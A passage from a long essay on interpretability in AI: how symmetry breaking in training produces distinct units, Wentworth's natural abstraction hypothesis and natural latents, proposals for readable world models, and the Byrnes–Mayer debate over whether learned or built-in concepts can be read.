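Something else has to push g away from 1. Adding a penalty of a²b² to the error, which is nonzero only when both units carry the feature, gives exactly g = 2. A penalty on the total activity |a| + |b|, like the one used in sparse autoencoders, pushes g in the same direction. On the circle a² + b² = 1, the total is 1 when one unit carries the whole feature and about 1.41 when the units share it equally.

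Dropout, a common training technique, also breaks the rotation symmetry, but unlike the overlap penalty it can work against having one unit per feature. If training switches off each unit half the time and doubles the output of the units that remain, the average output stays the same, but the average squared error rises because the output now fluctuates. The fluctuations are smaller when the feature is spread over both units. The resulting equation is da/dt = a(m − 2a² − b²). After rescaling, this is the case g = 0.5, where the units share the feature.

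The model is also limited to one feature. If "trunk" and "fins" each go through the same process independently, with g = 2 and random starting leads, there is an even chance that the same unit ends up carrying both. Each feature is still carried by only one unit, but that unit has two unrelated meanings, which makes the network harder to read. For each unit to carry only one feature, carrying one would also have to make it harder to carry another.

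Even in the best case, the model produces separate parts without labels. The equations are the same whether a and b measure a response to trunks or to a pixel pattern too faint to see.

### Symmetry breaking in training

Physicists studied this process in neural networks in the 1990s. Their favourite model was the soft committee machine, a network whose hidden units all have the same outgoing weight, so its output is the sum of their activities. A "student" network of this kind learns from examples produced by a fixed "teacher" network. At first, each student unit resembles all the teacher's units equally. Later, each may specialise, resembling one teacher unit more than the others.

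*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998) treats learning with two hidden units as a problem in statistical physics. The units specialise only above a critical amount of training data. Specialisation then increases as the square root of the distance from the critical point, the same law as x = ±√m. Simulations of the learning process agreed qualitatively. Here the equations for the whole network produce a pitchfork without anyone building it in.

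The symmetry also slows learning. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* (1997) describes plateaus on which the student's error hardly changes because its hidden units are still interchangeable. With training methods that amplify fluctuations, the student leaves the plateau much sooner. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* (2002) that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's units resemble each other. In terms of the two-unit model, there is less to gain from telling such units apart, so the push towards separation is weaker. When they used natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step to the geometry of the model, the plateaus disappeared at a very low learning rate.

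Ziyin and colleagues measured the effect in a small network with several layers. They started it with tiny weights, so its units were almost identical, and recorded when the distance between each pair of units passed a threshold. The units separated at different times, which coincided well with the periods when the error fell quickly. Ziyin and colleagues propose that much of deep learning consists of jumps of this kind. For large networks this is a hypothesis, and the coincidence in timing does not establish which change caused the other. They also point out that training can merge parts as well as separate them. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, favours symmetric states and can make nearly identical units collapse into copies of each other.

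A small experiment from January 2026 suggests that non-linear structure may develop late in training. Liu, Zheng and Qu, in *Physics of Feature Learning 1*, trained a network to predict a wavy function of ten variables and counted the units in its second hidden layer that were active for some inputs and silent for others. Only these units use ReLU's non-linearity. The count soon fell to about 14 of 100 and stayed there while the error stalled near that of linear regression. Then the count rose and the error began to fall again. The researchers present this as an exploratory observation on one task.

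*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026), a paper about when features form during training, also uses the pitchfork equation, with a noise term added. Yang trains a probe to describe a network's activity as several clusters, without affecting the network. At first, the probe's best fit puts all the cluster centres at the average activity. This stops being stable when the probe's precision, roughly how tight it assumes clusters to be, exceeds 1/λ, where λ is the variance of the activity in the direction in which it varies most. Past this point, the centres move apart along that direction, and the distance between them follows the pitchfork equation.

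The separation can take a long time to become visible. Just past the critical point, m is tiny, and the time a small difference needs to grow is proportional to 1/m. Yang found that in networks learning modular arithmetic, the symmetric state became unstable within about 40 training steps, but the visible change came thousands of steps later. Stronger weight decay shortened this delay, and without weight decay the change did not occur in any of the three runs. Someone inspecting such a network during the delay would see no structure and might wrongly conclude that none would form.

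Yang's analysis also predicts that all the cluster centres become unstable together and share the same set of possible directions, so small early differences determine where each centre goes. Yang looked for a similar effect in sparse autoencoders trained on the activity of the small language model Pythia-160M, and measured each dictionary entry's purity, the degree to which the words that activate it belong to a single part of speech. Entries that ranked in the top tenth after 5% of training ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for chance. Early position therefore matters a good deal, though the correlation across all entries was moderate, at 0.41.

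These results are stronger evidence for a pitchfork bifurcation in the probe than for one in the network. Yang derives the equation for the cluster centres, which belong to the probe. The sparse autoencoder is also a tool trained on a finished network, so its dictionary entries may settle into distinct roles even if the language model has no corresponding parts.

### How far the comparison with physics goes

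The mathematics of the pitchfork is the same in both fields. A thin ruler pressed from both ends stays straight up to a critical force, then buckles to the left or right. Near that force, the size of the bend follows the square-root law, whatever the ruler is made of. It is also exactly true that two units can swap without changing the output, and that a network starting in a perfectly symmetric state stays there under plain gradient descent.

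The broader comparisons are looser. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Deep Neural Networks*, Fok, An and Wang (2017) made an early, ambitious attempt to describe deep networks with the equations of quantum field theory. They hold that a non-linear layer breaks some symmetries explicitly and that training then breaks the remaining ones spontaneously, as in the two-unit model. Their potential energy is ½m²w² + ¼λw⁴, where w measures how far the weights are from a reference point and m² may be negative. The downhill force is −m²w − λw³, which has the same form as the pitchfork equation. They treat the learning rate as a temperature. In their account, lowering it below a critical value makes the symmetric state unstable, as cooling does in a magnet.

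That identification is an assumption, and so is the claim that a continuous rotation symmetry survives a ReLU layer. Godfrey and colleagues show by calculation that no such symmetry holds across all inputs. It can hold only for a limited set of inputs for which the relevant units are all switched on before and after the rotation, because ReLU then leaves their values unchanged. Fok and colleagues also compare the limited change that each layer makes to its input with the limit that the speed of light places on motion. The formulas are similar, but that gives no reason to expect parts that people can read.

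Networks also move differently from physical objects. Force determines acceleration in Newton's mechanics, but in gradient descent with very small steps it determines velocity, so there is no momentum. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (Tanaka and Kunin, 2021) shows that the learning rule can break symmetries of the error function. Tanaka and Kunin trained two copies of an image network whose output doesn't change when certain weights are multiplied by a constant. One copy started with larger weights. Both started with the same error but learned along different paths. Plain gradient descent does preserve rotational symmetry, but they note that learning rules with a different measure of distance need not preserve any symmetry. A designer can therefore also break a symmetry explicitly through the choice of learning rule, perhaps without meaning to.

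A ruler buckled to the left is the mirror image of one buckled to the right, so a person who understands one understands the other. The most important difference for anyone hoping to read a network is that the states it can settle into need not be related so simply. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on a standard logic task, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The runs produced six solutions in two families, which computed different functions although both gave the right answers on the task. Godfrey and colleagues found something similar in larger networks when they joined the early layers of one trained image classifier to the later layers of another. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling of units at the join, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at most layers, so much of the difference between the networks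 was harmless reordering and rescaling. But a general linear map at the join preserved noticeably more accuracy, so the units of one network were not simply those of the other in a different order.

Symmetry breaking can explain why a network has distinct parts, but it does not imply that another network will have the same ones. If different networks do learn the same features, at least part of the cause must be what they learn from. Symmetry breaking in the world itself may be part of that cause. In a magnet, for example, the direction of a few atoms reveals the direction of the rest, and some researchers therefore count such symmetry breaking among the sources of natural latents.

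## The view that the world supplies concepts people and machines share

John Wentworth, who proposed the communication prior, works mostly on the broader natural abstraction hypothesis. He thinks of an everyday concept as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. The hypothesis is that most human concepts work this way, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones because they live in the same world.

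Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, so an observer who starts out even slightly unsure soon knows nothing useful about individual molecules. Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, and soon every prediction anyone can make about the gas can be made from these three numbers. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly research update, Wentworth stresses that this is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person, because it is a fact about the gas.

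Living things face the same situation. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise washes out those effects before they reach the mouse. It does need to track the cat's position and direction, as would almost anything else that had to deal with the cat. This example comes from *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critical review of Wentworth's research. The reviewers point out that someone could accept that minds converge on similar concepts and still reject Wentworth's mathematical account of what those concepts are.

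Everyday evidence suggests that learners converge on some of the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Natural Latents* that babies must have singled out most of the likely meanings of words before hearing them, because they learn words from a handful of examples. An adult who sees snow for the first time doesn't need thousands of labelled photographs to learn what the word means. Neural networks also contain many features that people can name, and different networks seem to form some of the same ones. The agreement between people is the weakest part of this evidence, since people share a brain design as well as a world.

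### Two conditions on a summary

Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of 500 rolls of the same unfair die. A latent variable, written Λ, is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the die's bias. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)
Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

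Mediation means that once we know Λ, we can learn nothing more about either part from the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone, with at most ε bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The die's bias meets both conditions approximately. We can estimate the bias well from either batch, and once we know the bias, studying the first batch teaches us nothing about the second.

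Each condition is easy to meet without the other. A complete list of the first 500 rolls satisfies mediation, since it contains everything the first batch could reveal about the second, but it fails redundancy because nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. The number 7 satisfies redundancy, because we need no rolls to work it out, but it fails mediation because it explains nothing about the rolls.

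The two conditions together guarantee a translation between models. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of Alice, who thinks of some numbers as rolls of an unfair die, and Bob, who predicts the same numbers equally well with a complicated neural network. Suppose Bob's latent variables account for the whole connection between two batches of these numbers. Both batches reveal the die's bias, so the bias is part of that connection, and Bob's latents must determine it even if he has never thought about dice.

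Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either batch itself as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. So if Alice wants a latent she can compute from Bob's, whichever one he chooses, she must be able to compute it from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and asks which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually shows the answer, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer. But the theorem requires a latent that each part determines almost exactly, and many real summaries may satisfy only a looser, probabilistic version of this condition.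 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. An update to the *Natural Latents* post that presented the paper reports a fatal flaw in that proof, so the problem is open.

### A cooling magnet

A simple model of a magnet is a grid of atoms, each with a spin that points up or down. Each spin tends to match its neighbours, but heat flips spins at random. Above a critical temperature, the random flips dominate, and knowing a few spins doesn't help us predict spins far away. Below it, most spins settle in the same direction, either up or down. This spontaneous symmetry breaking creates a natural latent.

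Let M be the direction of most spins. Before we look, up and down are equally likely, so we have one bit of uncertainty about M. The simplest theory of magnets assumes that every spin responds to the average of all the others. The average alignment m then satisfies m = tanh(m·T_c/T), where T is the temperature and T_c is its critical value. Each spin matches M with probability (1 + m)/2.

| Temperature (T/T_c) | Chance that a spin matches M | Uncertainty about M after seeing one spin | After seeing five spins |
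|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 bits | 0.59 bits |
| 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.15 bits | 0.0007 bits |

In the middle row, two distant spins match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so each predicts the other well. Once we know that M is up, each spin is up with probability 0.9 whichever way the other points, which is mediation. One spin doesn't predict M reliably enough for redundancy, but five together do. In a real magnet, neighbouring spins stay correlated even when we know M, so the parts should be patches some distance apart.

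As the magnet cools, each spin remains equally likely to be up or down, so examining the spins one at a time would show no change. But each spin's direction becomes a better predictor of the others'. Chance determines the value of M, so two magnets that cool separately may end up pointing in opposite directions, but M is the right summary of both whichever way they point.

Something similar can happen inside a network. Suppose one part of a language model writes to the residual stream that the previous word was "Michael", and a later part reads this to predict "Jordan". Training could result in almost any direction representing this information, but both parts have to use the same one. Someone who finds the direction the first part writes therefore also knows which direction the later part reads.

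### Choosing the parts

Whether a natural latent exists depends on how we divide the world into parts. We can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Even a whole dog may be a poor guide to dogs in general, because it might have three legs, as *Natural Latents: The Concepts* notes. The parts have to be larger, such as groups of dogs, and the two conditions don't specify how large.

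A change of description alone can also destroy a natural latent. Suppose we describe the cold magnet by the direction of spin 1 and then, for every other spin, by whether it matches spin 1. This list contains the same information as the original description. But if we lose the first entry, we can learn nothing about M from the rest, because reversing every spin leaves all the matches unchanged. M is therefore no longer redundant.

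Wentworth argues that some ways of dividing up the world are already more natural than others. Because physical influences travel from place to place, it makes sense to treat nearby things as one part, but not to lump together five distant patches of space. The 2023 reviewers objected that physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, which is reasonable even though it mixes all the particles together. Wentworth's argument looks good enough for magnets and animals, but it is harder to apply to a network's internals, where every unit in one layer may connect to every unit in the next and "nearby" has no obvious meaning.

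Observers also differ in what they can sense. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any abstraction, someone could build an observer that fails to form it by giving that observer different senses. A system without colour vision has no use for "blue". The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only observers who make the same predictions about the same things. The hypothesis can survive in a weaker form, in which a capable learner could acquire the concept if it got the right sense, as the adult acquires "snow". But a person inspecting a machine with unfamiliar sensors would then have to learn some of its concepts too.

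### Too many versions of human values

Human values are a harder case than trees or temperatures. Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, argues that the trouble may be too many natural abstractions. People describe one another in several overlapping vocabularies, which contain more than one notion called "human values". A smoker's values could be what the smoker craves, what the smoker would choose after thinking it over, or what friends would cite to explain the smoker's behaviour. A machine may have none of these notions if none is natural, but if one is natural, the others probably are too, and they may shade into one another. The structure of the world would then rule out most candidate concepts, but people would still have to choose their examples carefully enough to separate the one they meant from similar ones.

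*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if efficient learning methods favour it more strongly and if it is easier to locate in efficient models of the world. An AI system would mostly use the most natural concept in each cluster of similar ones. The paper's guess is that the most natural concept of values is a minimal summary of "ideal values", the values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue.

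A commenter objected that this concedes the point, because the system would then learn something other than the values people wanted it to have. A defender answered that the minimal summary captures what the various models of human values have in common, and that an AI could safely pursue it. That seems doubtful, because the overlap between Steiner's two goals, being healthy and keeping one's organs, doesn't settle whether to become a cyborg, which is where a powerful system would need an answer.

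The problem is milder for an auditor who only wants to read a network. The auditor has to identify which notion of human values the network is using, but doesn't have to decide which notion is correct. Finding a feature that responds to talk of "human values" wouldn't be enough to show which notion the network is using.

Some human concepts may not be in the world in the way that temperature is. A commenter on *The Plan* suggests that "love" and "humour" may be natural only for minds built like ours. Another commenter, replying to Steiner, thinks this might not matter much for a narrow technical job, where the AI must understand side effects and safe shutdown but doesn't need a full account of what people value.

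### How a network might store a shared concept

The translation theorem is about information, and the same information can take many forms. A network could hold the temperature of a gas in the activity of one unit, spread it across a thousand units, or store it as something like an encrypted number. All three satisfy the theorem, because the temperature can be computed from what the network holds, but a person would easily recognise only the first.

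A natural latent can be hard to read because its components can be mixed without losing information. For example, any patch of a turning gear reveals both the gear's speed v and its temperature t, so it also reveals v + t and v − t. The second pair is as good a natural latent as the first, because each pair can be worked out from the other. The hidden units of a linear network have no meaning of their own for the same reason. The hypothesis therefore also needs the claim, listed separately in *Natural Abstractions*, that most minds draw on a nearly discrete set of abstractions that excludes arbitrary mixtures. Wentworth's partial remedy is to look for components that are natural over different chunks of the system. This separates v from t in the example, because a second gear meshed with the first reveals the first gear's speed but not necessarily its temperature, while the oil around the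 first gear reveals its temperature but not its speed.

The 2023 reviewers complained that Wentworth's results did not cover how a mind encodes its abstractions, and Wentworth agreed. Two years later, *The Plan* still lists this among the main open problems. One line of his research starts from physical systems like the gas. A second, which he describes as wide open, would compare how several trained networks store what they learn from images or video. Ideally, researchers would discover how networks store the structure of the world before knowing what that structure is, and could then read it from the networks.

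Networks plausibly store natural latents in some form. Any variable that explains the connection between two parts must contain at least as much information as the natural latent, so a network that has to pass information through a narrow channel can save space by passing on only the natural latent. But a useful concept can still be hard to learn. A commenter on *The Plan* pointed out that ordinary training only explores small changes to the current weights. If a solution needs 1,000 pieces in place before any of them helps, the time to find it is exponential in 1,000. If each chunk of up to 50 pieces reduces the error by itself, the time is exponential in only 50. Two networks in the same world might therefore learn different concepts because only one of them had a gradual route to a particular solution.

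If the hypothesis is right, designers don't need to build in human concepts, because the system will learn them in training. Someone still has to locate those concepts inside the system. Wentworth's plan for making AI safe depends on this step, since it involves searching a system's internal concepts for a suitable goal and then redirecting the system towards it.

### A world model written to be read

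Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes avoiding the search by building a world model, a store of knowledge about how the world works, that has no goals of its own and is written in a language people can read. Understanding it should be like learning a huge computer program and a new physics textbook at the same time, which is hard but doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand cells, economies and large programs by breaking them into parts and explaining the whole in terms of the parts. From this, Ruthenis concludes that the world itself can be described in steps, each simple given the ones before.

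Ruthenis expects the shortest complete description of the world to be a hierarchy that stores each piece of shared information once, at the level above the things that share it. A powerful enough compression method would then have to discover that hierarchy. For example, suppose we describe ten breeds of dog with 100 facts each, and 90 of those facts are true of all ten. Separate lists take 1,000 entries, but listing the 90 shared facts once under "dog", plus ten facts for each breed, takes only 190.

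This doesn't yet make the description readable, since the best compression might use a language people don't know. Ruthenis proposes measuring length in a language they do know, such as Python. If another language is better suited to the world, the compressor has to define it in Python first, and those definitions count towards the total length. A neural network would be a long definition because every weight adds to the length. A chain of simple definitions should be shorter, and a reader could use it to trace any unfamiliar term back to Python.

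Ruthenis adds that translating a program from one programming language to another adds at most a fixed amount to its length, however long the program is. This limits the length of the description but doesn't show that anyone could find it in a reasonable time. As evidence that someone could, Ruthenis points to how quickly human brains build good world models. Ruthenis thinks earlier attempts to learn symbolic models failed because they searched through symbolic structures one after another, and would allow any search method as long as the result is symbolic.

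Part of the plan is currently circular. To learn an abstraction, the system needs many examples of it, but the same abstraction appears in different data, as when a newspaper's front page describes different events each day. To recognise the examples, the system must already have learned the abstraction. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas about how to sort raw data into suitable sets of examples.

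Steven Byrnes objected that a good world model needs an agent that wants things, because there is no end to what one could find out and only an agent that cares about something can decide what deserves attention. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts, for example, could look for theorems in the patterns of wrinkles or test whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases. Ruthenis replied that designers could limit the data to the phenomenon they want to understand, and that the model wouldn't need to store every possible idea. People can imagine a triangular lightbulb without having stored it in advance, and a human operator could likewise choose which of the model's concepts to combine.

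This is a fair answer for inventions that combine known parts. It is weaker for discoveries that depend on finding the right question, because the operator would have to find it. It also returns some of the design work to people, who would choose what the model learns about even if they didn't choose its concepts.

Other commenters doubted the starting point. One said that people can't read most of their own world models: native speakers follow grammar rules they can't state, and scientists can't fully explain their taste in research problems. Ruthenis replied that "cat", "tree" and "grammar" are parts of a world model, and that people can retrieve and reason with these parts even if they can't break them down completely. The commenter granted that people would learn a lot from a model this readable, but guessed, with huge uncertainty, that it would be about four generations behind, with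 a readable GPT-10 about as useful as GPT-6.

The things people have managed to break into parts may also be a biased sample. Nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, though a simulation of its molecules gives the right answer. A commenter on *The Plan* used this example to suggest that textbooks contain neat diagrams because people don't bother to draw the tangled ones. If so, the existence of science shows that some of the world can be broken into simple steps, but not how much.

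Thomas Kehrenberg's *An introduction to modular induction and some attempts to solve it* (2025) tests the compression argument by trying to write down a suitable method. Kehrenberg begins with patterns that stay still in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The method stores each repeated pattern once and replaces every copy with a pointer to it. Larger patterns can point to smaller ones, which gives a readable hierarchy. But the method finds only exact copies, so it would miss a concept like "oak tree", because no two oak trees match atom for atom.

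To allow for variation, Kehrenberg next stores a prototype P for each concept and a program that turns P into each instance I₁, I₂, and so on. Apart from some bookkeeping, the total length is K(P) + K(I₁|P) + K(I₂|P) + …, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that produces P, and K(I₁|P) is the length of the shortest program that produces I₁ from P. Minimising this total gives the useless result of one concept whose prototype is the entire world. A single large program can share code between all its parts, so splitting it into separate concepts can only make the total longer. This is a serious problem for the claim that the shortest description will be well organised.

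A commenter replied that the single large program would probably contain parts that work like separate functions, because otherwise it wouldn't be the shortest program. That may be true, but a person would still have to find those parts, as interpretability researchers try to do with neural networks.

Kehrenberg's last attempt forces the division by limiting the complexity of each concept. Each concept is a function that generates its instances, and no function may exceed a complexity limit θ, though it may use simpler functions below it. The idea comes partly from people, who also seem to have a limit on how many parts one concept can have. Kehrenberg doesn't know how to set θ, and the limit can be evaded. Several small functions could together form an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and the whole world could then be encoded in one long input to it. Kehrenberg considers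 the problem unsolved even for a world that never changes, but expects almost any method that solves it to find physical concepts like "diamond". Kehrenberg is less hopeful about "friendship".

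## The view that people can read only what matches concepts they already have

Ruthenis and Kehrenberg hoped that a world model built from symbols would be easier to read than a neural network. Wentworth had argued in 2022 that symbols make little difference, because readers get most of the meaning from the English words attached to them. If so, people can read any kind of structure only as far as they can match its parts to concepts they already have.

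The complaint predates modern neural networks. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized programs that stored facts such as "happiness is a state of mind" by linking a node named HAPPINESS to a node named STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, a later essay that retells the criticism, points out that the HAPPINESS node has nothing inside it. McDermott advised programmers to replace such names with meaningless ones and see whether they still admired their work. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, for example, makes the program sound much less clever but doesn't change how it runs.

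In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), Wentworth applied the same test to a well-known diagram of cause and effect. In the diagram, the season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The labels make the meaning of each part seem obvious, but the calculations don't use them. The same equations could describe a model in which the season affects bedroom temperature and how much a person exercises, both affect the person's sleep, and sleep affects the next day's work.

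Wentworth agreed that connecting variables to the world isn't the job of such a model, but he thought interpretability was about making that connection. Researchers who find a unit that responds reliably to trees have learned what the unit corresponds to in the world. Anyone reading a causal model without its variable names has the same task and no better method. Even a designer who names a variable "tree" still has to check that it corresponds to trees, and the name can make the check look unnecessary. Wentworth therefore thought it might be lucky that neural networks were winning, because at least people don't assume they understand a unit that has no label.

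### A graph without its labels

A small example shows how much a reader can work out without labels. Diagrams like Wentworth's, with probabilities attached to the arrows, are called Bayes nets. Suppose someone finds a Bayes net inside a machine, with five variables, A to E, that can each be on or off. A is on half the time. B is on with probability 0.8 when A is on and 0.2 when A is off. C is on with probability 0.2 when A is on and 0.8 when A is off. D is on whenever B or C is on. E is on 90% of the time when D is on, and never when D is off.

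The reader can already answer some useful questions.

| What the reader sees or does | Chance that D is on | Chance that E is on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Sees that B is off | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Forces B off | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Seeing that B is off suggests that A is off too, which makes C more likely to be on. Forcing B off gives no information about A, so C is still on half the time. The reader can also work out that B and C are competing explanations for D. When D is on, B is on with probability 0.60, but that probability drops to 0.32 if the reader learns that C is also on.

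Even without labels, the reader can predict what the model will do and change it, so the model is partly inspectable. But the reader can't predict what will happen when somebody turns off the water supply, because nothing in the model shows which variable, if any, is the sprinkler.

If the reader has Wentworth's five names and an ordinary knowledge of sidewalks, the arrows rule out all but two of the 120 ways to assign the names to the five variables. A must be the season, D the wet sidewalk and E the slipperiness, but B and C could each be the sprinkler or the rain. The probabilities don't help, because swapping B with C and swapping A's two states gives back the same model. The same kind of symmetry allows two hidden units to be swapped. Watching the machine on a rainy day would show which variable is the rain.

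The structure therefore greatly helps someone who already has the right concepts. Someone who applied the bedroom, the exercise and the sleep instead would find that they fit the arrows equally well. Someone with no concept of slipperiness would know only that E usually follows D.

The missing-labels argument shows that a reader needs information from outside the model to learn what its parts mean, but not that the reader must already have the concepts. Someone with no concept of slipperiness could form one by watching what turns E on, at least in a model with five variables.

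### How many parts have no name

Steven Byrnes thought Wentworth's post made a true and important point, but that its title was too strong. Suppose a neural network needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic model needs only M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic model is easier to read. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, nobody can read either, and it's misleading to call one less interpretable. At a minute per parameter, reading 5,000 parameters would take about 83 hours, and reading a trillion would take almost two million years.

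Byrnes argued that probabilistic models look readable today because they typically have only a handful of parameters. A probabilistic model with general intelligence would have billions of unnamed nodes and connections that a learning algorithm had inferred from data. Byrnes expected that people would be unable to read such a model without a revolutionary advance in interpretability.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post thought deep learning models are hard to read mainly because they are learned. A neural network can be perfectly readable if someone chooses the meaning of every unit in advance and sets the weights to match, but then nothing has been learned. On this account, logical and causal models have a reputation for clarity because people usually write them by hand.

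Some differences between the two kinds of model would remain at any size. Suppose researchers discovered that a neural network was performing inference on a huge Bayes net, combining many local probabilities into an answer. Someone replying in the same discussion pointed out that this would be a big advance even if the Bayes net itself remained unreadable, and that a designer who used a Bayes net from the start would already know this. Wentworth accepted that probabilistic models might be somewhat easier to read, but he still thought the central problem, matching internal parts to things in the world, was the same for both.

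### Byrnes and Mayer

Byrnes returned to this argument in November 2024 in a discussion with Johannes Mayer. Mayer proposed in *Goal* that researchers design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of producing them through training. The algorithms would stay fixed and only the world model they built would change, which should make the whole system easier to reason about.

Byrnes replied that the project is hopelessly impractical if programmers have to write facts like "tires are black" into the source code. But if a learning algorithm works out such facts from unlabelled data, he argued, the result will be a giant data structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". The designers would then have to define the AI's goals in terms of entities they couldn't identify, and it would be hard to guess how those goals would apply in new situations.

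Mayer thought that even a list of numbered entities would be progress, because researchers don't understand the internal structures of neural networks at all. He also hoped that general rules that don't refer to the human mind could make a world model clearer. Programmers already make C code easier to follow by avoiding "goto", a command that jumps to another point in the program.

Mayer's best example was modular arithmetic, the kind people use with clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2. A neural network can learn to do it with Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. The obvious Python program is a single line, (a + b) % 12. The network's method would be harder to understand than that line even if it were translated into Python. Mayer concluded that Wentworth's statements were all true but implied something totally wrong.

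Byrnes replied that the Python line has no unlabelled parameters, whereas no general intelligence could do any real task without them. He suggested comparing an image classifier with 100 million weights to one written in 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names, and said the Python would be only a little easier to read. Mayer answered that people can prove things about code or automatically transform it into clearer equivalent code. He guessed that some readable image classifiers would take hundreds of lines at most. Byrnes pointed out that people easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object.

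Byrnes is more convincing on this point, since even a program with one line per kind of object would need tens of thousands of lines. But both were guessing at the size of a program nobody had written. Mayer's example shows that two systems with the same behaviour can differ greatly in how hard they are to understand, so the same might be true of learned systems.

Mayer also argued that people may not need to read the world model if they understand the algorithm that builds it well enough to guarantee certain properties in every world model it builds. Byrnes replied that this already describes machine learning, since people understand the code that trains and runs a language model but not the contents of its weights. He also argued that knowing the format of those contents doesn't reveal much about what matters for safety, such as the difference between advising a person and manipulating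 one. He invited Mayer to assume that the world model was a Bayes net and spend as long as he liked working out what followed for safety, and said he expected the answer to be "very little".

Byrnes also mentioned that language models arguably rely on human knowledge and concepts, an advantage Mayer's system might lack. A system designed with a clear algorithm but no built-in concepts could follow procedures that are easy to understand, yet use concepts that are stranger than a language model's.

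### The case for building concepts in

If people can read only what matches their own concepts, it seems natural to build a basic framework of those concepts into the system and let learning fill in the rest. Sutton's bitter lesson is an argument against doing this to improve performance, but the purpose here is to make the result readable.

The most practical argument comes from a researcher in probabilistic programming who commented on Wentworth's post. In program synthesis, a learner searches for a program that explains its data, building it from parts that people have supplied. In a 2015 model of handwriting by Brenden Lake and colleagues, the parts are pen strokes. Even when the learner sees a letter for the first time, it explains the letter as a set of strokes and the relations between them. Another model describes a series of measurements as a combination of trends, cycles and sudden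 changes, so a person can check whether the result contains a cycle.

People can read these programs because the modellers chose what the learner could express. Even if the learner gives a part a useless name such as "f17", the reader can still see that it is a stroke. The researcher distinguished this clarity of structure from clarity of names, and expected that language models could eventually supply the names. These models were already starting to recover the meaning of code with deliberately scrambled variable names.

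Byrnes accepted this about handwriting. But he imagined researchers eventually building a program that covered everything from the colour of tires to the tricks mathematicians try on a certain kind of problem. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated, and he doubted that its structure would still be readable. He also asked how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions of the physicist Ed Witten. Natural language autoencoders have since begun to do this for neural networks.

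Another commenter proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. The researcher gave three counterexamples, which were the Unity game engine, which models the physical world; Pixar's software for simulating light; and GLEAMviz, which simulates global epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand in full, but people designed and built all three. Byrnes agreed that the rule was an exaggeration and preferred "too simple to be sufficient for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The three programs show that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. But people wrote them using their own concepts, so they are evidence for what a built-in structure can do when people also supply its contents.

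A second argument for a skeleton is that it would let designers set up oversight before training. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, imagines designers who want an AI to value trees. To write a rule that looks up how many trees the AI believes there are, they would need to know where in the network the concept "tree" will form and how the network will encode it, and nobody knows this before training. If the designers reserved a place for "tree", they could write the rule in advance, along with a monitor or an off switch. A skeleton would also help with process-level feedback, which needs some readable reasoning to start from. For example, a person who wanted to object to the inference from fingers to fish would know where to find it.

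Built-in structure also limits what a system can compute. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that neural networks are the worst case because almost nothing constrains how they compute. More structure should leave less room for dangerous computations and give people less to inspect.

### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

Byrnes accepts that learned world models will be unreadable by default, but he doubts that designers can fix this by setting concepts apart. He argues that for any skeleton meant to cover the world, people can write only a tiny part of what a capable system has to know, and the system must learn the rest from unlabelled data.

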